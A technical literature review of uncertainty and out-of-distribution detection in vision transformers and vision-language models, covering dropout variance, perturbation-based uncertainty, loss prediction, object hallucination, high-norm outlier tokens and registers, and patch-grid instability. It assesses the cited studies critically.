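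Researchers disagree about what to do with uncertain tokens. *Fast SAM2 with Text-Driven Token Pruning* (2025) speeds up SAM2, a segmentation model, by discarding some tokens. It applies dropout in layers 3 to 5 of the encoder and measures the variance of each token's attention values before the softmax. It gives extra protection to tokens with high variance because they tend to lie on hidden objects, thin structures or motion blur, where careless pruning does the most harm. Blur and occlusion are sources of aleatoric uncertainty, so the dropout variance evidently reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

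Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, suppressed the uncertain visual tokens. They used 1,000 dropout passes as their reference measurement of uncertainty, then looked for a faster method.

### Shift under a small perturbation

Their replacement measures how far each token moves when the pixels change slightly in the most disruptive way:

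1. The encoder processes the original image x and stores its features.
2. An optimiser adds faint noise δ to the image and adjusts it over 100 steps to make the encoder's features differ as much as possible from the original ones. After each step, it scales the noise back to stay within a fixed limit. This procedure is a standard attack called projected gradient descent.
3. At several early layers l, the method measures the distance that each token has moved:

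   U_{l,i} = ‖f_{l,i}(x + δ) − f_{l,i}(x)‖

4. It rescales each layer's distances to run from 0 to 1, combines the layers, standardises the result and turns it into a binary mask of uncertain tokens.

Seo and colleagues found that the resulting maps closely resembled those from dropout and took about a fifth of the time. Dropout used 1,000 passes and their method used 100 steps, but the speed-up was less than tenfold because each step also needs a backward pass to work out how to change the noise. Their comparison doesn't show how well 200 dropout passes would have done in roughly the same time.

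They also prove that the perturbation gives an upper bound on a token's differential entropy, which measures how widely a continuous vector is spread. A standard inequality shows why such a bound is plausible. If a vector with d coordinates has a root-mean-square distance of r from its average, its differential entropy h satisfies

h ≤ (d / 2) log(2πe r² / d)

so a vector that can move only a little cannot have high entropy. The proof assumes that the encoder's hidden states change little under the attack. Seo and colleagues found that the change was smallest in the early layers, and so they take the map from those.

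The bound guarantees low entropy for tokens that shift little under the perturbation. The method instead flags tokens that shift a lot, which could have high or low entropy. The bound therefore does not justify flagging them, and the support for that comes from the resemblance to the dropout maps.

The two measures also differ in that dropout changes the network and keeps the image fixed, while the attack does the reverse. A token can be sensitive to faint noise even if its content is common in the training data, so the attack is at best an indirect measure of epistemic uncertainty.

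### Predicting the model's loss

A model can also learn to estimate its own errors. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, attach a small network u to the image representation e(x) and train it to predict the classification loss L_task, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. In its basic form, the objective is

L = L_task + ( u(e(x)) − L_task )²

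The method treats L_task as a fixed number in the squared term, so the model can't reduce that term by making its own loss easier to predict. Classification and uncertainty estimation still conflicted when trained together, because both shape the same representation. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore stop the uncertainty term from changing the representation. They also replace the squared difference with a ranking objective, which trains the network to rank images by their loss. The output then has no natural scale, so a value of 2 does not mean an expected loss of 2.

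Kirchhof's thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), explains why it uses loss prediction rather than embeddings with a spread, which had also performed well. Training already computes the loss, so the method needs no repeated sampling, and it works with any loss.

The kind of uncertainty it captures follows from what the loss contains. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that the predicted loss approximates the expected loss for the given input. For the usual classification loss, this splits into two parts:

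expected loss = H( p(y | x) ) + KL( p(y | x) ‖ π(x) )

Here p(y | x) gives the true probabilities of the labels, and π(x) gives the model's predicted probabilities. The entropy H is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose a model assigns 50% each to husky and malamute. If the photograph is so blurred that it is equally likely to show either breed, the expected loss is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If the photograph clearly shows a husky, the loss is also 0.69, but all of it comes from the KL term.

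The second part of a good classifier's loss is small on images like those in the training set, so the network mainly learns to predict aleatoric uncertainty. If the classes are dog breeds, an image of a wolf has no correct label, so there is no loss to predict. The network still outputs a number for it, but training doesn't ensure that this number is high.

### Uncertain patches and invented objects

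Text-generating models sometimes mention things that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. In one example from Seo and colleagues, the widely used open model LLaVA-1.5-7B described several people, a bench and a handbag that were not there. Most explanations attribute these errors to the language model, which may add a bench because benches often appear in similar scenes. Seo and colleagues looked for a cause in the vision encoder.

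Researchers measured the dropout variance of every visual token and grouped the most uncertain ones, the top one standard deviation, into bins. For each bin they calculated three scores from CHAIR, a test that compares captions for 500 images with the objects the images contain. CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and F1 measures the quality of the description. As variance rose, both CHAIR scores rose and F1 fell, with p-values below 0.05 in rank-correlation tests.

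A p-value measures how surprising a trend would be if there were no relationship. It is a poor measure of the relationship's size, so these p-values are weak grounds for calling the relationship strong, as Seo and colleagues do. Averaging within bins also hides most of the variation between images. If the share of faulty captions rose in even steps from 30.0% in the lowest of ten bins to 30.9% in the highest, the rank correlation across bins would be a perfect 1, but an image's bin would hardly help predict whether its caption is wrong.

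Scene complexity could also produce the correlation. An image of a busy street has many small, partly hidden objects, which may raise the variance of its tokens, and a longer description of it has more chances to include a mistake.

### What masking uncertain tokens shows

The intervention partly addresses this problem by comparing the same images with and without the uncertain tokens. Seo and colleagues mask these tokens during self-attention in the middle layers of the vision encoder to reduce their influence on the rest of the image. Neither the encoder nor the language model needs any training.

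Masking lowered both measured uncertainty and the two CHAIR scores, again with p-values below 0.05. The researchers tested three models with five methods of choosing the next word, and report that masking significantly reduces invented objects and combines well with earlier remedies. Besides CHAIR, they used two larger benchmarks:

- POPE has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Its hardest third, the adversarial split, asks about absent objects that often occur with those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.
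- AMBER combines descriptions with yes-or-no questions. Seo and colleagues used 5,928 of its prompts.

Masking raised the F1 score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.3% to 80.0% on POPE's adversarial split. The split has 3,000 questions, so a gain of this size corresponds to about 20 more correct answers.

The result also depends on how the evaluation code extracts the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* that the same run of LLaVA-1.5-7B could score either 82.2% or 76.1% on this split. The lower score came from comparing two vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no" that the model never generated, because it always used versions with a capital letter and a leading space. This 6.1-point difference is almost nine times the gain from masking. Seo and colleagues do not state how they extracted the answers. If they used the same method for both scores, the gain could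 still be real, but comparisons with other papers' results would be unreliable.

If masking the most uncertain tokens reduces invented objects, this supports the claim that some of those objects originate in the vision encoder. To show that the tokens' uncertainty matters, it would also have to work better than masking the same number of random tokens, because removing any part of the image could make a model mention fewer things, including fewer wrong ones. The fall in uncertainty after masking adds little evidence, since suppressing the tokens with the highest variance can be expected to lower the remaining variance.

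*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) links individual mistakes to individual image regions. When a model names an object that isn't in the image, the method covers the regions the model attended to most while naming it, then has the model describe the image again. If the object disappears from the description, the method attributes the mistake to visual uncertainty. If the object remains, it attributes the mistake to the language model's expectations about the scene. The test doesn't separate these causes perfectly. If covering a bus shelter removes an invented bench, the shelter may have looked like a bench, or the model may associate shelters with benches.

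This experiment could be a better test of patch uncertainty. If dropout variance identifies the cause of hallucinations, it should be higher in regions whose removal makes an invented object disappear than in other regions of the same image.

There is some independent evidence that weaknesses in the encoder lead to such errors. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that a few steps of a small-perturbation attack sharply reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance on POPE. This shows that disturbed visual features can cause wrong answers, but not that the most easily disturbed tokens cause the errors on unaltered images. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) found that, in older captioning models, invented content correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty about the words than with aleatoric uncertainty, though both correlations were weak.

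None of this tests OOD detection. The photographs show ordinary scenes, and the invented objects are mostly everyday things such as cars and handbags. The mask from the perturbation method would also be hard to use as an OOD score, because the method rescales the values within each image. The mask therefore marks some tokens as uncertain even in a clear photograph of a husky, so it cannot distinguish that photograph from an image full of unfamiliar objects. The shifts before rescaling might distinguish them.

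### Applying an image-level loss predictor to each patch

Loss prediction normally gives one uncertainty value per image, but a vision transformer makes it easy to get a map of uncertainty across the image. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, applied Kirchhof and colleagues' method to satellite and aerial images. They trained classifiers and loss-prediction modules on whole images, then fed each patch token separately into the trained module, which returned one uncertainty value for each 16 × 16 pixel patch.

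The researchers removed the most uncertain images from several datasets and found that a separately trained model's average loss on the remaining images generally fell. The exception was Flair, a collection of aerial photographs from France with a resolution of 20 centimetres. But when they defined an image's loss as that of its worst pixel instead of the average over all pixels, the loss fell almost ideally on Flair too. The image-level uncertainty evidently reflected the most difficult part of the image, so they measured the uncertainty of individual patches to locate that part.

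For the maps, Kondylatos and colleagues used a large vision transformer trained on BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images of Europe, and compared its output with the per-pixel loss of a separate segmentation network. The maps showed higher uncertainty over snow in Flair and over clouds in MARIDA, a collection of images of coastal waters. But they write that the estimates do not always match the per-pixel loss, because the module never learned to locate uncertainty within an image. They support both findings with example maps, which do not show how often the estimates match the loss.

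There are at least two reasons to expect a mismatch. The module was trained on vectors that represent whole images, so a single token is a different kind of input. It was also trained to predict the loss of one classifier, whereas the comparison uses the errors of another network with a different task. Some disagreement could therefore occur even if the module perfectly identified where its own classifier has difficulty.

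High uncertainty on snow and clouds is also hard to interpret. Clouds hide the ground, which makes the correct label uncertain no matter how much training data the model has. But BigEarthNet excludes images with extensive cloud, cloud shadow or snow, so heavily covered scenes were rare in training. The uncertainty could come from missing information, unfamiliar content, or both.

Kondylatos and colleagues also tested the modules on the removed images. For all four sizes of vision transformer, modules trained on Flair gave these images higher uncertainty than they gave clean BigEarthNet images. Modules trained on ImageNet did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

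On the Earth-observation datasets, the ImageNet modules' uncertainty estimates were generally worse than random ones, although the image features from the ImageNet encoders worked about as well as those from encoders trained on satellite or aerial images. The poor estimates matter for OOD detection because a detector has to work on new kinds of images. Modules trained on Earth-observation data did work in new regions, such as Chile and New Zealand, and even on marine images after training on land. They did best when the resolution was similar to that of their training images.

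### Token entropy under local tampering

An attacker can design a small, high-contrast sticker that makes a vision transformer misclassify almost any photograph it appears in. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that tokens overlapping such a sticker had higher entropy than the other tokens.

The method computes this entropy from the d coordinates of the token z itself, whereas the entropy described earlier uses class probabilities. It turns the coordinates into probabilities with a softmax, p = softmax(z / T), where T is a temperature. The entropy is high when the coordinates have similar values, whatever the token depicts, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the content.

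For detection, the method compares p with q, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. It uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H( (p + q) / 2 ) − H(p) / 2 − H(q) / 2

This measure is zero if the two distributions are identical and at most log 2. The method sets its threshold on clean images to give a chosen rate of false alarms. It selects the 2, 4 or 8 tokens with the highest values and alters them at random until the sticker loses its effect. Altering about half of the sticker was enough. Accuracy under four kinds of attack stayed within two to three percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

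The algorithm by Chattopadhyay and colleagues examines the tokens right after the model has turned the pixels into vectors and added the positions, before any attention. At that stage, each token is still a linear function of the pixels in its own patch. The method therefore detects unusual pixel patterns, although they argue that working with tokens lets them detect the attack in the semantic space in which the model reasons. Detecting pixel patterns suits an optimised sticker with extreme contrast. A mattress on the road has ordinary colours and textures, and these experiments give no reason to expect its tokens to stand out.

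### What a proper test requires

To test whether an uncertainty measure predicts errors in individual patches, researchers need to know which patches the model gets wrong. Segmentation labels can show this if the uncertainty and the errors come from the same model. A faulty caption doesn't identify the patch that caused the mistake.

The closest test of this kind comes from self-supervised learning. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes S-JEPA, a model trained to predict the vectors of hidden patches from the visible part of an image. S-JEPA includes a random variable z that represents what the visible part leaves open. Sampling z several times gives several predictions for each hidden patch, and their spread serves as the patch's uncertainty. An encoder that receives the whole image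 provides the true vector, so the error can be measured for every hidden patch.

Across patches from many images, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.33. It fell to 0.16 within single images, and to 0.08 with another test procedure, so much of the overall correlation came from differences between easy and difficult images. If both quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.16 means that the more uncertain of two patches has the larger error about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty does not reliably locate errors within an image.

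This result concerns patches that the model cannot see, so it may not apply to the other measures. But it shows why a proper test should report correlations within images. Differences in difficulty between images could also produce an association between uncertain tokens and faulty captions, such as the one Seo and colleagues found.

Calibration, here meaning that predicted error rates match actual ones, is a separate requirement. Variances, token shifts and ranking scores are not probabilities, so calibrating them first requires converting them to probabilities using labelled data. Rescaling reduced S-JEPA's calibration error from 0.180 to 0.068. A detector that only ranks patches doesn't need calibration, but a fixed threshold works only if the same value means roughly the same risk in every image.

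Finally, an OOD test has to include unfamiliar objects that are easy to see as well as familiar objects that are hard to see. Suppose a measure gives an uncertainty of 0.1 to a sharp image of a car, 0.8 to a blurred image of a car and 0.2 to a sharp image of a mattress, which is the unfamiliar object. The measure could predict errors very well on a dataset with many blurred cars, yet a threshold of 0.5 would reject the blurred car and accept the mattress.

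| Study | Error known for each patch | Calibration tested | OOD separated from hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | No, only for captions and answers | No | No |
| Kondylatos and colleagues | Yes, but for another model | No | No |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | No, only the location of the sticker | Only the false-alarm threshold | No |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

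None of the four studies meets all three conditions. The road-anomaly benchmarks from the previous section could supply much of what is missing, since they label unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. Researchers would have to add blurred and partly hidden cars as difficult known objects, and record where the model is wrong. They could then compare the four uncertainty measures with methods such as PixOOD on the same images.

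## Why can a patch token misrepresent its patch of the image?

A patch token can misrepresent its patch because every layer of a vision transformer mixes information among the patches, and CLIP's training does not require a token to keep describing its own location. In many models, a few tokens lose most of their local content and store information about the whole image. A region score or an anomaly map can therefore be high or low in one area for reasons unrelated to what the image shows there. Researchers have studied this mostly in classification and segmentation, so the effects on OOD detection are largely inferred.

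### How attention changes a token

Leaving out normalisation, self-attention updates the token z_i of patch i as follows:

z_i ← z_i + Σ_j a_ij V z_j

The weights a_ij add up to 1, and V is a trained linear map. The first term keeps the token's earlier content, and the sum adds content from all the tokens. If 60% of a sky token's attention weight is on patches that show a husky, much of what the token gains in that layer is about the husky. CLIP-B/16 repeats this step in every layer, so a sky token can end up resembling "husky".

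### Outlier tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found an extreme form of this problem. They had noticed that LOST, an algorithm that uses patch features to find objects without labels, worked well with DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps showed isolated spikes in plain background areas, and the tokens at these spikes had norms (vector lengths) about ten times as large as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens, or about six in an image with 256 patches, had norms above 150.

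To find out what these outlier tokens contain, the researchers trained simple linear models on one token at a time.

| Test | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position predicted exactly | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average error in position, in grid steps | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Accuracy on CUB (bird species) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
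| Accuracy on aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

An outlier token contains less information about its own patch than other patch tokens do, yet a classifier given a single outlier token can identify a bird species almost as well as one given the class token. Outliers mostly occur where a patch looks like its neighbours, as in a clear sky. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models reuse the tokens of these redundant patches to store and process global information.

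Ordinary tokens aren't purely local either. A single ordinary token, chosen at random, was enough to identify the correct class out of ImageNet's 1,000 for about two thirds of the images. This is partly because objects often fill much of an ImageNet photograph, but attention probably contributes too.

Only the three largest DINOv2 models had outliers. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had them even in its base size, and most OOD detectors use a base-size CLIP. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found roughly as many outliers in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, if not more. They also found attention spikes on tokens of ordinary length in DINOv2-L, so a filter based on length would miss some odd tokens.

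### What outliers could do to local scores

Region scores such as L-MCM use cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. An outlier token's large norm alone therefore does not distort them, but its global content might. In a photograph of a husky under a clear sky, an outlier token in the sky could match "husky" well. The region score would then partly repeat the image-level score, and a high value in the sky would not mean that the sky contains anything familiar.

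But this effect may be limited, because L-MCM takes its region features from CLIP's value projection, and Darcet and colleagues observed that this projection seems to filter out the outliers in OpenCLIP. They based this on example maps and left the cause for later work. Even if the same holds for OpenAI's CLIP, the projection would not restore the local content that an outlier has lost. Cosine similarity also scales what remains to unit length, so a weak, accidental match with a class name could still affect the score.

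Anomaly maps are more sensitive to outlier tokens if they use distances that depend on token length. A token of length 200 is at least 150 away from any token of length 50, whatever their directions, so an outlier token in a patch of ordinary sky could cause a false alarm. Including enough outliers among the normal reference patches should reduce these false alarms. *AnomalyDINO* reduces false positives by masking out background patches, but it attributes them to background noise in general, so the result doesn't show that outliers caused them.

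A token's length (its norm) can also distort its variance under dropout. If dropout changes every token by the same percentage, a token ten times as long has 100 times the variance. Comparing an uncertainty map with a map of token norms would reveal this distortion.

### Registers, with and without retraining

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Like the class token, registers start from learned values that are the same for every image, but the model discards them at the end. After training with registers, the patch tokens no longer had outliers, and the registers held the global information instead. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but models usually use four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

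Adding registers raised DINOv2's success rate with LOST on one Pascal-VOC test from 35.3% to 55.4%, but slightly lowered OpenCLIP's, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The researchers attribute OpenCLIP's result to the value projection, which LOST used for that model. A linear model predicted the positions of ordinary tokens with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with them, so removing the outliers doesn't make the other tokens more local.

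Outliers can also return as models grow. *DINOv3* (2025) reports high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas when the model was scaled to 7 billion parameters. Register tokens removed them more completely than a change to the attention mechanism did.

Most released CLIP models have no registers, and retraining them is expensive. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining. In OpenCLIP-B/16, the outliers appear after the sixth layer, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer consistently have large activations at the outlier positions. The method finds such neurons by averaging activations over those positions in many images. It then adds one empty token, copies each neuron's highest activation to it, and sets that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. This moves the outlier to the added token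 without changing ImageNet accuracy. Setting the neurons to zero without copying their activations elsewhere lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model evidently depends on having the outliers somewhere.

The same neurons can put an outlier on any chosen patch. In typographic attacks, a misleading word written on an object makes CLIP misidentify the object. Moving outliers onto the word cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, and covering the word's pixels cut it to 7.6%. An outlier can therefore keep a patch's content from affecting the model's output.

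This suggests that a detector could miss a small unfamiliar object if an outlier fell on it, because the object could disappear from both its own token and the global feature. A plain mattress would be at greater risk than a detailed object because its patches resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but their method could be added to an existing CLIP detector without retraining the encoder.

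*Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2024) repairs the tokens without changing any neurons. It finds tokens that differ sharply from the rest and replaces them with values interpolated from the surrounding patches. Before the repair, ordinary tokens attended too much to these anomalous tokens and too little to their own surroundings, so an anomalous token can also degrade the tokens of other patches. A small unfamiliar object may also produce a token that differs sharply from its neighbours, so interpolation could remove the evidence an OOD detector needs.

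### Do registers improve OOD detection?

In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025), Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues compared DINOv2 models trained with and without registers. They trained a linear classifier on ImageNet-1k and used six other datasets as OOD data. The classifier received the class token and the average of either the patch tokens or the registers.

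| Model size and score | No registers, patch average | Registers, patch average | Registers, register average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, energy | 58.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| Large, energy | 43.8% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Giant, energy | 24.7% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Base, highest softmax probability | 40.0% | 37.1% | 33.5% |
| Large, highest softmax probability | 40.1% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| Giant, highest softmax probability | 39.2% | 37.9% | 34.0% |

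*Average FPR95; lower is better.*

Models with registers did better in every row, but outliers may not be the reason. The largest improvement came from the base model, in which Darcet and colleagues found no outliers at the output. The models were also trained separately, so they may differ in other ways. With the softmax score, changing to a model with registers lowered FPR95 by only 1 to 3 points. All these scores are for whole images, so the experiment doesn't show whether registers improve region scores or anomaly maps.

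Using the registers themselves brings a further gain, but it may also make a detector respond to covariate shift. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) found that registers make an image's overall appearance easier to read out. Adding them to the average patch token raised the explained variation in mean colour from 73.5% to 82.0%. Exchanging only the registers of two images usually changed the brightness and sharpness of the reconstruction towards those of the other image. Responding to such differences could help the detector reject an OOD collection with a distinctive look, but could also make it reject a husky photographed in unusual light.

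### Background patches that resemble the class token

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that long vectors are only a symptom. They measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the box around the image's main object.

| Model | Most similar patch inside the box |
|---|---|
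| Supervised ResNet | 68.4% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 42.7% |
| Supervised vision transformer with registers | 41.5% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 53.9% |
| OpenCLIP vision transformer | 39.8% |
| OpenCLIP vision transformer with registers | 37.6% |

Registers removed the long vectors but didn't improve this result. The original DINO transformer, which has no such vectors, also reached only 45.3%.

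The researchers then removed patches from the input images of a supervised ViT-B/16. Removing up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy and raised it by up to 1.2%. Removing 70% starting with the least similar reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The patches the model needed to recognise the object were therefore mostly those least similar to the class token.

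Shi and colleagues call the cause lazy aggregation. Training labels apply to the whole image, and attention connects all its patches, so information about the object can spread into the more numerous background tokens. As evidence, they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer. This raised the share of images with the most similar patch inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. They also describe the background as a shortcut on which the model relies. The removal test is evidence against this, because deleting background pixels should reduce accuracy if the model recognised objects by their backgrounds. The results fit better with the idea that background tokens store information about the object.

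Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model forms the class vector during training:

1. It smooths the sequence of coordinates within each patch token with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from one coordinate to the next.
2. It computes a stability score for coordinate j of patch i, S_ij = x̂_ij / (|x̂_ij − x_ij| + ε), where x is the original value, x̂ the smoothed one and ε a small constant.
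3. For each coordinate, it averages the original values of the K patches with the highest scores. These averages form the class vector.

The table compares ways of pooling the patches in OpenCLIP-B/16. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation | COCO segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
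| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 53.1% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| LaSt-ViT, K = 98 | 56.2% | 75.9% | 18.0% |

The remedy clearly works for segmentation, but the explanation is less convincing. The order of a token's coordinates is arbitrary, so it isn't obvious why smoothing along that order should favour objects. The score also grows with the value itself, so the selection partly resembles taking the maximum, which on its own gives most of the improvement on VOC. Even with LaSt-ViT, CLIP's most similar patch was inside the box in only 50.1% of images.

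The most vulnerable OOD detection methods use similarity to the class token or to the image's class to decide which patches matter. They may emphasise the background and discard the object. If background tokens match the name of a known object nearby, the region score there will be too high, and a map of unfamiliar areas will understate their extent. Conversely, information about a mattress could spread to the road around it, causing the method to flag the wrong area. Lazy aggregation might also contribute to LoCoOp's tendency to treat parts of the object as background, though that could have other causes.

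Shi and colleagues did not test any OOD detector. The closest attempt at a correction is *CLIP-driven Outliers Synthesis for few-shot OOD detection* (2024), which builds on the observation that CLIP's patch–text similarity maps can be inverted, with the background matching the class name better than the object does. It uses the difference between CLIP's own map and a corrected one to separate the object from the background before training.

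### Interference between class and patch tokens

A standard vision transformer processes the class token and the patch tokens with the same weights, although the class token has to summarise the image and the patch tokens should describe its parts. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found signs that this causes interference. Attention makes the two kinds of token more similar, and the normalisation before the next attention step pushes them apart, to a cosine similarity near or below zero. The researchers suspect this repeated separation uses capacity that could otherwise improve the features.

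They gave the class token its own normalisation weights, which increased the parameter count by only 0.05%. In a large DINOv2 model, average segmentation quality rose from 64.5% to 65.6%, and classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Separating some of the query, key and value projections as well raised the segmentation gain to about two points, with 8% more parameters and no additional computation. Separate weights in the first half of the layers provided nearly all the benefit. The starting model already included a measure against outliers, so interference seems to be an additional problem.

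These experiments used DINOv2 and a supervised model, and did not include CLIP or OOD detection. If CLIP behaves similarly, its region features are probably less precise than they could be, but the results give no reason to expect scores that are consistently too high or too low. The similarity between a patch and the class token depended strongly on whether it was measured before or after normalisation, so a detector that weights patches by this similarity could select different patches in each case.

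### Outliers that move when the crop shifts

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, made two crops of each image, one shifted by exactly one patch horizontally and vertically. In CLIP-B/16, 169 of the 196 patches in each crop also appear in the other, with identical pixels but in different positions. The remaining patches form a strip at the edge. If a patch's content determined whether its token became an outlier, the same shared patches should produce outliers in both crops.

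Instead, they often moved. The researchers compared the class token's attention in the two crops by measuring the average distance, in patch widths, that the attention would have to travel to turn one map into the other. They did this separately for outliers and other tokens.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2, base size | 0.6 | 7.0 |
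| SigLIP2, base size | 3.8 | 7.2 |

SigLIP2 is another model trained on images and text. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when attention is concentrated on a few outliers, moving even one of them produces a large distance, while attention spread over 150 tokens changes less. But if the outliers had stayed in place, their distances would have been close to zero. The DINOv2 result also shows that its base model can have outliers in the second-to-last layer, which Ro and colleagues examined, even though other researchers found none at the output.

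For an OOD detector, this instability could make a local score jump between nearly identical video frames. An alarm might move from one part of the sky to another, or a small object might be detected in one frame and hidden by an outlier in the next. To check for this, a detector could score two crops shifted by one patch and give less weight to alarms that don't stay on the same content. Ro and colleagues did not test this check, and it would miss errors that are the same in both crops.

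### When the patch grid cuts through an object

Shifting an image by less than a patch changes the contents of its patches. Suppose an unfamiliar object measures 16 × 16 pixels and the model uses patches of that size. If the object lines up with the patch grid, it fills one patch. If the image shifts by half a patch both horizontally and vertically, the object covers a quarter of each of four patches. A score based on the most unusual patch would probably be lower in the second case, although the object hasn't changed.

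Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, reduces this effect by running the model with four grid positions, shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all. The method aligns the four outputs with the original pixels and averages them. The disagreement at pixel p can be measured as

σ²(p) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖F_k(p) − F̄(p)‖²

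where F_k is the feature from grid position k, F̄ is the average feature and K is the number of positions.

| Test | One grid position | Four grid positions |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation on ADE20K, DINOv2 | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Segmentation near object edges in street scenes, DINOv2 | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Matching points between images, DINOv2 | 24.4% | 28.2% |

Segmentation improves modestly, and part of the gain comes from averaging any set of shifted predictions. On street scenes with DINOv3, segmentation quality was 52.9% with one pass, 53.2% with four ordinary shifts and 53.5% with the four chosen grid positions. Four passes took about four times as long as one, and eight positions brought no further gain.

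Ercan's experiments cover segmentation, depth and matching, but not OOD detection. In an anomaly map, averaging would probably make a small obstacle's score depend less on where the grid falls, but it could also lower the score when the grid is best aligned with the obstacle. Keeping the highest of the four scores instead would catch more obstacles but also raise more false alarms. The disagreement σ² would be a poor OOD score by itself, because the edge of an ordinary car can change the contents of a patch just as much as the edge of a mattress.

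### One patch, many possible tokens

A patch's token also changes when the model receives a slightly different crop of the image around it. In *A Patch is More Than a Token*, Wang and Ma (2026) created 32 views around each of 4,096 patches by varying the scale, shape and position of the crop. They used 16 views of each patch to describe how its token varies and the other 16 to test that description with frozen DINOv3 models. They then repeated the experiment on another 4,096 patches.

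Each description is scored by the share of the variation in the test views that it explains, compared with using the original token alone. The 16 observed tokens explained 55.0% to 72.3%. A smooth region fitted around the original token, with at most eight directions of variation, explained 70.8% to 79.6%. A region fitted to another patch did not work as well, so the variation is partly specific to each patch. These percentages do not show how large the variation is, so a token that hardly moves could have the same result as one that moves a great deal.

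This variation could raise or lower a patch's OOD score, so a patch near the threshold might count as familiar in one crop and unfamiliar in another. Averaging the scores over several crops should make the decision more stable. Unusually large variation might also indicate unfamiliar content, but the edge of an ordinary object could cause it too. Wang and Ma tested neither idea. If each of CLIP-B/16's 196 patches needed its own 16 crops, a complete map would require 3,136 additional passes, so it would be more practical to recheck only the few patches flagged as unfamiliar.

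## What do the token uncertainties of a text-generating model say about the image?

The token uncertainties of a text-generating model help predict whether its answer is wrong, but there is hardly any evidence that they help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The better uncertainty measures separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of roughly 65% to 80%, depending on the questions. Asking the model directly whether an image fits a list of classes does detect OOD images. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 94.6% with a version of this method called Reflexive Guidance.

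### How a model can be sure of every word and wrong about the image

Uncertainty about the visual tokens that enter the language model is different from uncertainty about the words it generates. Suppose a text-generating model is shown the wolf and asked, "What breed is this dog?" The question implies that the animal is a dog, and the model answers "Siberian husky", giving "Siberian" a probability of 97% and "husky" 99%. If a single alternative gets the remaining probability each time, the entropies are 0.13 and 0.06, about as low as for a real husky. The second value comes from language habits and has little to do with the photograph, because hardly any other word follows "Siberian" in a text about dog breeds.

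Entropy can also be high when the model is right. If the model is equally likely to answer "A wolf", "This is a wolf" or "The photo shows a wolf", the entropy of the first word is 1.10 nats, although all three answers mean the same thing.

Whether such a score works depends on what it has to detect. Tests for invented objects usually count broad categories such as "dog", so they don't count the error of mistaking a husky for a malamute as an invented object.

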